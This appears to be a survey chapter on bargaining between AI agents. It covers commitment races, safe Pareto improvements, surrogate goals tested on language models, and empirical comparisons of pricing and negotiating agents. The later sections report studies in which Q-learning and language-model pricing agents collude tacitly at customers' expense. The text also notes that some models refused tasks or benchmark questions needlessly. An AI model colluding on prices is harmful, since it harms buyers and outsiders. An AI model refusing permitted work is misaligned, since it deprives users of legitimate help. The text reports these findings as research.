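The ability to make binding commitments does not always benefit both sides. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too early can be disastrous. Such an agent gives in once it learns that its counterpart has made a commitment, because resisting would only make things worse, so the counterpart gains by committing first.

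The two delivery robots at the narrow bridge show how this happens. Suppose each company can either wait or bind its robot to go ahead at every meeting, without knowing what the other company has done. A robot that waits gives way if it finds the other is bound. If both wait, they take turns.

| | Company 2 waits | Company 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 waits** | 1.75, 0.5 | −1.5, 2 |
| **Company 1 commits** | 5, −1 | −10, −10 |

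If each expects the other to wait, both commit and both get −10. This is a game of Chicken, like the choice between stubborn and flexible agents. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, company 1 commits with probability 0.14 and company 2 with probability 0.28. Their average payoffs are 0.85 and 0.29, less than they would get by taking turns, and both commit about 4% of the time.

Commitments can also conflict when both sides mean to be fair. Suppose two players are in the version of Bach or Stravinsky where they can choose Bach at most three quarters of the time. Player 1 has committed to reject any payoff below 3, its payoff under the Nash welfare function. Player 2 has committed to reject any payoff below 1.6, its payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky function. No agreement satisfies both, so they get nothing, although the payoffs under the two functions differ by only 0.2 for player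 1 and 0.1 for player 2.

Agents can discourage such races by refusing to reward whoever commits first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one has committed to demanding $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second agent accepts with 80% probability, the first expects 0.8 × $6 = $4.80, less than it would have got by asking for $5. This applies the principle in Yudkowsky's essay on fairness that nobody should profit from an unfair demand. But the second agent has to adopt this policy before it starts giving in to commitments, and both agents still get nothing in a fifth of such encounters. *Safe Pareto improvements*, which change how agents bargain without leaving any principal worse off, are meant to make such failures less harmful.

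*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic, but gives one approach only a 75% chance of working. That approach assumes that both parties can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be open to threats. Early AI agents may not be so careful, and people could bind them before the agents can think the problem through.

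*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand more control to their agents. The principals then couldn't withdraw a commitment that turned out to be a mistake. The paper's human example of such a mistake is Red Lobster's offer of unlimited shrimp, which some people blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

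## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Agents that can bind themselves may still commit to incompatible demands, and no design covered so far is certain to prevent this. But principals can arrange in advance for a failed bargain to do less harm. It is hard to do this without changing what each side gets when the agents agree, and if that changes, the principals have to bargain over the arrangement too.

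A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. Let G be the game that the agents play on their ordinary instructions and G′ the game they play on the new ones. Π(G) and Π(G′) are the outcomes they reach. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty, for every principal *i*

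Here uᵢ is principal i's real payoff, which may differ from the payoffs in its agent's instructions. A higher average payoff would not be enough, because principals who disagree about how their agents would have played also disagree about the average.

### The disputed desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to an agent, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army:

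| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by raising an army, whatever the other does, so under ordinary instructions only the four top-left cells matter. They form a game of Chicken in which war follows if both sides make demands.

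Suppose both countries now tell their agents to raise no army, and to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side instead of its real value of 1. The agents then face this game:

| | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **No army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers match the top-left corner of the original table, so the agents should make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, they now clash without armies, and each country's actual payoff is 1 instead of −3. The payoffs for every other outcome are unchanged.

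In the symmetric equilibrium, each country's agent demands the desert with probability 1/4. War breaks out in one case out of sixteen and each country averages 0.75, while under the new instructions each averages 1. But the countries do not have to accept this estimate or any other. A country that is sure its rival will back down expects 2, so it would reject a fixed agreement that paid each side 1, but it loses nothing by accepting the new instructions.

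The instructions must depend on what the other side does, because a country that was alone in giving up its army would get −5. Each agent follows the new instructions only if its counterpart has matching ones, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this in a program game, where agents read each other's code. They prove that such instructions form an equilibrium if ordinary play already gives each principal at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

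### Do agents play equivalent games in the same way?

The desert example relies on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever their counterparts do, and removing such actions does not change how they play.
- If no such actions remain and two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the agents play both in the same way.

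The first assumption can fail when a game is repeated, since tit-for-tat cooperates even though defecting is better in any single round. The second can fail because people who have to coordinate without talking often pick whichever option stands out, and new labels can change which one does. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that anything that affects the decision in this way should count as part of the game. They also show that an agent could satisfy both assumptions by removing the inferior actions, ignoring the labels, and looking up its move in a book that lists each type of game only once. Language models do not work this way, since their choices can depend on wording, so a developer would have to test whether a model satisfies the assumptions or train it to do so.

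Many games have no harmless clash to put in place of the harmful one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get round this with *token games*. The players write down moves that have no effect in themselves, after committing to what they will really do for each combination. If they can also commit to payments, they can improve this version of Chicken, where an arrow marks each change:

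| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 → −6, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 → 2, 5 | 3, 3 → 3.6, 3 |

Suppose player 1 writes "swerve" and player 2 writes "dare". In reality player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, which gives them payoffs of 6 and 1. Player 1 then transfers 4 to player 2, leaving them with 2 and 5. Player 1's new payoffs are all 0.8 times the old ones plus 1.2, so its incentives have not changed. Keeping incentives unchanged is also why two written dares must still hurt the players so much. The countries in the desert example could remove the harm completely only because their agents acted on payoffs that were not real.

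Players can also recover the remaining expected loss by selling a security to an outsider. Suppose the 6 in the table were a 5, so that every outcome except a crash gave a total of 6. When both write "dare", the players could avoid actually crashing and pay the 24 points they save to whoever holds the security. Each still ends up with −9, so daring is as risky as before. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the security pays out with probability 1/36 and is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6.

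Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several of these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the principals pay each other made safe improvements much more common and much larger, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the gains could be divided in many ways. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to a third party that decides which game others will play.

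### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an extra aim that a principal gives its agent so that threats will target it instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care just as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. The victim may still pay, but if they refuse, the extortionist makes the sphere instead of killing someone.

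Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a commercial example. A rival threatens to pay for negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that leaving would cost the business 10 and earn the rival 10. The advertising would cost the rival 5 and do 50 of damage. The business's agent gives in to such threats with probability 0.6, and the rival always carries out a threat that fails. On average:

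- The rival gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.
- The business loses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26.

The business could make its agent care as much about the rival burning $5,000 as spending it on advertising. If the rival then threatens to burn the money and the agent reacts as before, the rival still gains 4 on average, but the business loses only 0.6 × 10 = 6, because burning the money does not harm the business. Managers who chase sales also have aims that differ from their owners', but they gain at a competitor's expense, while here the rival loses nothing.

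This works only if the rival believes that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Suppose the rival is only 90% sure, and expects that an agent faking the goal would ignore the threat to burn money. It then puts that threat's chance of success at 0.54 and its value at 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 5 = 3.1. The advertising threat is still worth 4, so the rival chooses it instead. When the two threats cost the same, any doubt makes the surrogate goal useless.

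The business could respond by making its agent less willing to give in to advertising threats. If the probability of giving in fell to 0.5, an advertising threat would be worth only 2.5 to the rival, which would switch to threatening to burn money. But a rival that had never heard of surrogate goals might threaten advertising anyway, and the business's expected loss would then be 30 instead of 26. Without this measure, a rival that doesn't believe in the surrogate goal leaves the business no worse off than before.

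### Why a principal might still refuse

The case for such designs is that principals can adopt them without agreeing on what is fair, predicting how their agents would have bargained, or giving up bargaining power. An agent that refuses all threats, by contrast, makes threateners worse off. Baumann warns that they may then punish the principal to discourage this policy, and that the punishment would harm what the principal really values.

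One reason to refuse is that the counterpart may demand more when it has less to lose from failure. Suppose two companies are dividing 100, and going to court if talks fail would leave each with 20 after costs. Company 1's agent can ask for 50, which company 2's agent always accepts, or for 60, which it accepts 70% of the time. Asking for 60 yields 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 on average, so the agent asks for 50. Now suppose the companies agree to replace the court case with a mock trial that leaves each with 40. Asking for 60 then yields 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 on average, so the agent asks for 60. Company 2 now gets 40 whether or not its agent accepts, less than the 50 it would have received by refusing the mock trial.

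A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that would prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart agrees to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that asks everyone for 60 because it expects most counterparts to accept a mock trial meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for 50 without that expectation. The agenda leaves open whether counterparts would insist on foreknowledge independence. If they do, a principal may have to install a surrogate goal before its agent makes any other bargaining commitments.

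Counterparts also have to be able to see that an agent has adopted a surrogate goal. They usually learn what an agent values by watching what it spends resources on, but a good surrogate goal should not affect the agent's ordinary behaviour. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that a rival will therefore believe in the original goal but doubt the surrogate one. The agent could spend resources on the surrogate goal to prove that it is real, but its principal would see this as a waste. Baumann hopes that developers can instead make the goals of AI systems open to inspection, which is hard with neural networks. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify only after the event.

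A surrogate goal can also make an agent easier to threaten. A stranger who would have to spend 20 on advertising to do the same damage would leave the business alone, because the threat would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But anyone can threaten to burn 5, and that threat is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The business now expects to lose 6 to someone who was no danger before. The agent could instead react only when a threatener burns as much as the advertising would have cost that threatener, but it may not know the amount.

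That lack of knowledge can also leave the surrogate threat less attractive than the original one. If the original rival can secretly get its advertising for 3, threatening to advertise is worth 4.8 to it and threatening to burn 5 is worth only 4, so it threatens advertising. To attract this rival, the business would have to let it burn less than 3, which makes threats more profitable for every threatener. Baumann (2019) models this trade-off in *Surrogate goals and private information*. A threatener might also combine both threats to raise the stakes. Baumann's earlier essay suggests letting the agent's concern grow with the size of the surrogate harm, so that threateners can raise the stakes without involving the original goal.

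### When each principal has its own reason to agree

An improvement that benefits everybody if everybody adopts it could still fail because each principal prefers to stay out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, examine when this happens. They let principals hold any beliefs about each other's programs, including mistaken ones, subject to a few conditions. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

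| What the assistants choose | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each principal expects the other to give way, both assistants insist on their favourite slot and both principals get nothing. To prevent this, each principal can add a *renegotiation* routine to its program:

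1. The program checks whether its counterpart also has such a routine. If not, it does what it would have done anyway.
2. If so, both programs work out what they would have done without renegotiating.
3. If both name the same improvement on that result, such as slot 3, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their original choices.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal can always add some routine of this kind without expecting to lose by it, provided the principal is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. The original choices stand unless there is an agreement, in which case the result is at least as good. The principal may also expect no gain, so predicting that it will add the routine means assuming that it does so when indifferent.

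This leaves the problem of choosing which safe improvement to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. It can recreate the original dispute, since each country might insist on instructions that give it the whole desert after an unarmed clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent could accept whichever safe improvement its counterpart demands, because even the less favourable one avoids war.

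DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that requires less compliance. Each program announces a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that each principal is then willing to accept outcomes that give everyone at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff a principal gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game this is 1 for each, the result of meeting in slot 3. A principal can safely offer this payoff because the counterpart gets no more than it would have got by giving way completely. The scheme guarantees nothing higher, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average.

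The proof requires a principal to be certain that its counterpart won't respond to the offer by bargaining harder, which is questionable. Suppose assistant 1 always insists on slot 1 and assistant 2 would have given way half the time, so that principal 1 averages 1.5. If assistant 1 now offers slot 3 whenever they clash, principal 2 gets 1 whether its assistant gives way or not. Assistant 2 therefore loses nothing by insisting every time, which would lower principal 1's average to 1. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, accepts that the published program can be exploited in this way and needs reworking. The proposed remedy is to withhold the fallback from any counterpart that bargains harder against agents that offer it. An agent would then have to verify how its counterpart would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

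### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can react to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

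They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which the responses to surrogate threats matched its usual responses to ordinary ones.
- A three-step method used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
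- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond as it would to any ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate the probability that the model would give in. Their main measure was the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the method in place and the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it. A model that gave in to 60% of ordinary threats and 40% of surrogate ones would score 0.04, while a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning matched the two probabilities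 most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them. To look for wider side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly installed surrogate goal might, for instance, waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The approximate change in behaviour was:

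| Method | Change in probability of preventing the burning |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. The three-step method looks like the better choice, since it handles surrogate threats nearly as well as fine-tuning does and interferes less with everything else.

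These models are old by the standards of late 2026; the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. The prompts also shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made a match trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions to correct both tendencies.

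No agent played the threatener, so the experiments do not show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or redirect its threats toward it. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing, whereas a real business might answer negative advertising with its own campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

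## Which agents do principals do best to choose in experiments?

A principal can reason in advance about a surrogate goal or a welfare function, but it is much harder to predict how one trained agent will fare against another. Researchers therefore run agents against each other and measure the payoffs, as Clifton and Riché did with L-TFT. The general method is *empirical game-theoretic analysis*:

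1. Choose a few candidate agents.
2. Simulate every pairing many times and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as the learning game and solve it for an equilibrium.
4. Add candidates that might do better, and repeat.

*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) acknowledges that the first round covers only a small part of what principals could deploy. An equilibrium found this way is stable against the tested candidates but may not be stable against others. The averages also contain sampling error. The table grows fast, too. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) points out that the number of profiles is the number of candidates raised to the power of the number of players. With ten candidates, two principals make 100 profiles and four make 10,000, or 715 if the four principals are interchangeable.

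Researchers often rank candidates by their average score against all the others. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this *uniform score* is −1.55 for tit-for-tat and −1.9 for always defect. A second measure, *NE-regret*, is how much a principal loses by deploying a candidate when everyone else plays the equilibrium. If the others deploy tit-for-tat, always defect has a regret of 0.8. If they deploy always defect, tit-for-tat has a regret of 0.1, despite its better uniform score.

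### Pricing agents that meet after training

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, applied this method to two firms that repeatedly set prices. In their main setting, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

exp(8 − 4p₁) / (exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. In the single-round equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22. To maximise their joint profit, both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34. If one then cut its price to 1.65, it would earn 0.41 and the other 0.19, so the firms face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for high prices that algorithms produce without anybody having designed them to collude.

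Earlier studies had found such collusion between Q-learning agents that trained together for about 1.5 million rounds. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of each price's value in each situation. After every round, it moves the relevant estimate towards what it just experienced, by an amount that depends on its *learning rate*. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of these agents and then matched agents from different pairs, as would happen if firms trained their agents separately.

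They sorted the trained policies by two measures. *Paired cooperativeness* is the average long-run value that a policy and its training partner get from playing each other, starting from random prices. *Cooperative robustness* is the corresponding value when the policy faces an opponent that plays the best reply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperate can score high on the first measure but scores low on the second, because the best reply to it is to defect. Tit-for-tat can score high on both. This gave three categories:

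- **Less colluding** policies are in the bottom third for cooperativeness and the middle third for robustness.
- **Colluding** policies are in the top third for cooperativeness and the bottom third for robustness.
- **Robustly colluding** policies are in the top third for both.

A candidate combined one of these categories with a learning rate of 0.5 (fast), 0.05 or 0.005 (slow). A tenth candidate started from random estimates and learned fast. Most games lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues also tested language models and agents based on *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a method that favours actions with high past rewards or few trials. These are some of the equilibria they found when both firms had a unit cost of 1:

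| Agents and setting | Chosen in equilibrium | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10,000 rounds | Colluding, fast | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, 3,000 rounds | 83% robustly colluding, slow; 17% less colluding, fast | about 0.245 |
| Q-learning, 10,000 rounds, with pessimistic agents available | Robustly colluding and pessimistic, fast or medium | 0.25 |
| UCB, 10,000 rounds | Colluding or robustly colluding, 0.5 learning rate | 0.30 |
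| GPT-5 mini, 50 rounds | Two versions primed with cooperative histories | 0.31 |

All these payoffs are above the competitive payoff of 0.22, so principals who choose selfishly from these candidates can end up with agents that collude. Shorter games favour robust agents because agents have less time to recover from exploitation. Pessimistic agents start with lower estimates of what they can earn, so they are satisfied sooner and explore less.

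The first equilibrium gives principals little protection against a rival that switches agents. Against a colluding, fast-learning agent, a robustly colluding, slow-learning one also averages 0.28, but the fast learner's payoff drops to 0.24. A rival could therefore switch to the slow learner without noticeably lowering its own payoff, and the fast learner would lose two thirds of its gain from collusion. When Luo and colleagues tested more learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibria consisted only of robustly colluding agents. The firms then kept about 40% of the possible gain from collusion.

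The set of candidates matters even more for UCB. UCB agents colluded more than Q-learners did, but many were easy to exploit. When Luo and colleagues added the randomly initialised Q-learner to the UCB candidates, it entered the equilibrium, even though it was a poor choice among Q-learners.

Unequal costs reduced collusion. When one firm's unit cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the low-cost firm, which had less reason to share the market, chose agents that colluded less, while the high-cost firm mostly chose robustly colluding ones. The low-cost firm earned about 0.36 and the high-cost firm about 0.19, compared with 0.31 and 0.17 under competition. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, although by these figures the firms still kept just over a quarter of the possible joint gain. An earlier study found that firms kept 76% of that gain with a larger cost difference,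 but it gave both firms identically configured algorithms.

### Language models as sellers, and strangers that do not adapt

The language-model candidates differed in their instructions and in the history of play they saw first. One of the two successful versions was given a history of games against tit-for-tat and a suggestion to predict the other seller's strategy and respond to it. The other was given a history of games against a robustly colluding Q-learner and no suggestion. Each version was the best reply to the other. The first could restore cooperation after a price war by repeatedly returning to a high price.

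When given no history or suggestion, GPT-5 mini mostly charged the competitive price, so a principal's choice of context can matter as much as its choice of model. The evidence is limited because each pairing had only 40 runs, each agent could choose from only four prices, and the differences between the best candidates were within the margin of error.

Agents that train together gain an advantage that they lose when paired with agents they did not train with. Jointly trained Q-learners could reach over 80% of the gain from full collusion with little or no further learning. But when Luo and colleagues paired separately trained Q-learners for 100 rounds and let neither adapt, most earned less than they would have under competitive pricing. A firm can earn less than this if its rival undercuts it. For instance, when one firm charges 1.93 and the other charges 1.47, the first earns 0.12 and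 the second earns 0.37. The separately trained LOLA agents in the Bach or Stravinsky game had a similar problem.

### Choosing among language models

Most principals will choose a ready-made model rather than train one. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run them. Every pair played five games, with 300 independent runs of a single round.

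In Chicken, Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions of the same model never dared. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible payoff to 100 for the best, the 8B model averaged 69.6 and the other two averaged 87.5 and 87.3.

Whether a cautious model is the best choice depends on its opponents. Consider the version of Chicken in which both players get 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. Suppose that opponents go straight with probability q. Going straight then yields 40 − 70q on average and swerving yields 30 − 30q, so going straight is better if q is below one quarter. A principal that expected to meet only Granite's cautious versions would do best to deploy the daring one. Against the study's mix of opponents, however, the daring model lost more from crashes than it gained.

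Model size was also a poor guide to the average payoff. The correlation between them was 0.37 overall, 0.66 in Cournot competition and 0.12 in the Stag Hunt. Llama 3.3 70B did best in Cournot competition but was among the worst in Chicken. The smallest Granite model did best in Chicken and in a second-price auction, where it always bid its true value. A principal should therefore test a model in games like the one it will play and against the opponents it is likely to meet.

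Mammadli and colleagues also tried programs that choose which model to use each round. In Cournot competition, a program that knew its opponent scored 80.7 on a measure that weighted payoff and low running cost equally. The best program that had to learn from results scored 47.7, worse than the best single model.

The models were small by late-2026 standards, so their dispositions are weak evidence about frontier systems. They could not negotiate, and because they saw only the current round, they could not reward cooperation or punish defection. Even with these restrictions, differences between models were hard to measure. The share of differences that the tests could detect kept rising until about 150 runs, and some comparisons were still unclear at 300.

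### A model that changes the result without being used

Adding a candidate model can change the outcome even if no principal deploys it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, study two principals, Alice and Bob, who choose models to bargain for them, and a regulator who sets the market's rules to get the fairest outcome. Fairness in bargaining is 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², where p is one side's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a split of 55 to 45 scores 0.99.

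In Shapira and colleagues' example, four models are available at first, and the regulator picks rules under which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.99. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. They call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

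To see how common it is, they used records of about 80,000 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 models. They calculated the effect of adding each model to every possible set of the others, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and regulatory aim. Releasing a model often helped one principal and hurt the other, and in up to about 30% of these cases nobody used the new model.

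Letting the regulator ban one model made matters worse, raising the share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator maximised fairness. The regulator re-optimises both the rules and the ban after each release, so a new model has more ways to shift the regulator's decision.

These results are calculations from laboratory games, and the models were from 2024 and early 2025. They also assume a regulator that knows every equilibrium and changes the rules after each release. A slower regulator would be harder to manipulate this way, but it would often keep outdated rules, since the best rules changed after 43 to 53% of releases.

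### Models that advise both sides

So far each principal has had its own agent. But if many people follow the same model's advice, its provider may in effect play both sides of a game. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses providers that each maximise their clients' total payoff, assuming that clients meet at random and always follow the advice.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role, and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect:

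- The large provider's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
- The small provider's clients average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider cannot improve on this. If it told all its clients to defect, they would get −4, because they mostly meet one another. If it told clients in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect, they would average −2.7.

Cooperation therefore arises in a single round, without contracts or punishment, but each client of the large provider would do better with the small one. By the same calculation, this arrangement breaks down if the large provider's share falls below 60%, because the small provider then gains by telling some of its clients to cooperate. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave the question of clients switching providers to future work.

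A large share can also be an advantage. In a game that rewards whoever is in the majority, the larger provider does better, and in another game a medium-sized provider does best. If no provider advises more than one role, shared advice does not change the equilibria of a single round.

Repeated play allows many more outcomes, because Shaki and colleagues prove that an approximate version of the folk theorem holds for patient providers. A provider can see that too many clients defected, but not which provider advised them, so the providers take turns making occasional secret test moves. If another provider deviates during a test, the combined change is larger than the tester could have caused alone, which clears the tester. The others punish a provider that deviates too often during its own turn.

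The results are purely theoretical. They hold only if clients are obedient, market shares are known and providers care about their clients' total payoff, which current developers may not do.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

In the pricing games, the sellers' agents avoid conflict at their customers' expense. In the market that Luo and colleagues used, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the two sellers' combined profit by about 0.23 per round. It also lowers *consumer surplus*, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, by about 0.39. Monopoly pricing is the ideal outcome when measured by the sellers' joint welfare, but customers lose more than the sellers gain.

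*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether sellers using different language models would still collude. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. When all four used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72% when all used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% when all used a small DeepSeek model. Sellers that all used GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

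Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the others priced a few cents below it. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A seller would therefore prefer to price just below a rival that sets high prices, but four DeepSeek sellers did much worse together than four Gemini sellers. Lee did not test markets in which three sellers used one model and the fourth used another, so we can't tell from the results whether a single seller would gain by switching.

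*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents. Lee cites field research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

How a principal sets up its model also affects customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of past results, and chose a probability for each price only once every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. Most standard learning algorithms also reached competitive prices, although some took millions of rounds. A seller's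 model and prompt are therefore not enough to tell whether its agent will keep prices high.

Buyers' own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, harming buyers without any agreement to do so.

### Whose welfare should count?

One answer is that the design criterion should consider only the principals' interests. Its purpose is to identify agents that principals will agree to deploy, and they have no reason to deploy agents that give up profit for outsiders. On this view, protecting outsiders is the job of the law. But as Lee points out, competition law generally requires an agreement, and pricing agents can collude without one. The law may have more difficulty with sellers who choose their agents separately than with sellers who openly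 agree to deploy agents that maximise their joint profit. It is also unclear who should be liable, since the seller whose agent raises prices may profit least.

Another possible criterion is the total payoff to everybody affected. In the two-firm market, profits and consumer surplus add up to about 1.16 at competitive prices and 1.00 at monopoly prices, so collusion does worse by this criterion. But the total is highest when both firms sell at cost, which leaves them with no profit. Neither firm would voluntarily choose an agent that sells at cost, so applying the criterion would require taxes, subsidies or regulation. Agents would also have to estimate the payoffs of people who take no part in the game.

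A compromise is to maximise the principals' welfare provided that outsiders do no worse than they would have without the cooperation. The freight companies' agents could still take turns at the loading dock, which would speed up deliveries, and two states could still avoid a war, but sellers' agents could not hold prices above the competitive level. The baseline is hard to choose, because outsiders can lose when a conflict ends, as customers do after a price war. If the price war had pushed prices below cost, ending it might not be unjust to them. Somebody would have to decide which benefits outsiders are entitled to keep, and agents that cannot see one another's costs may not know the competitive price.

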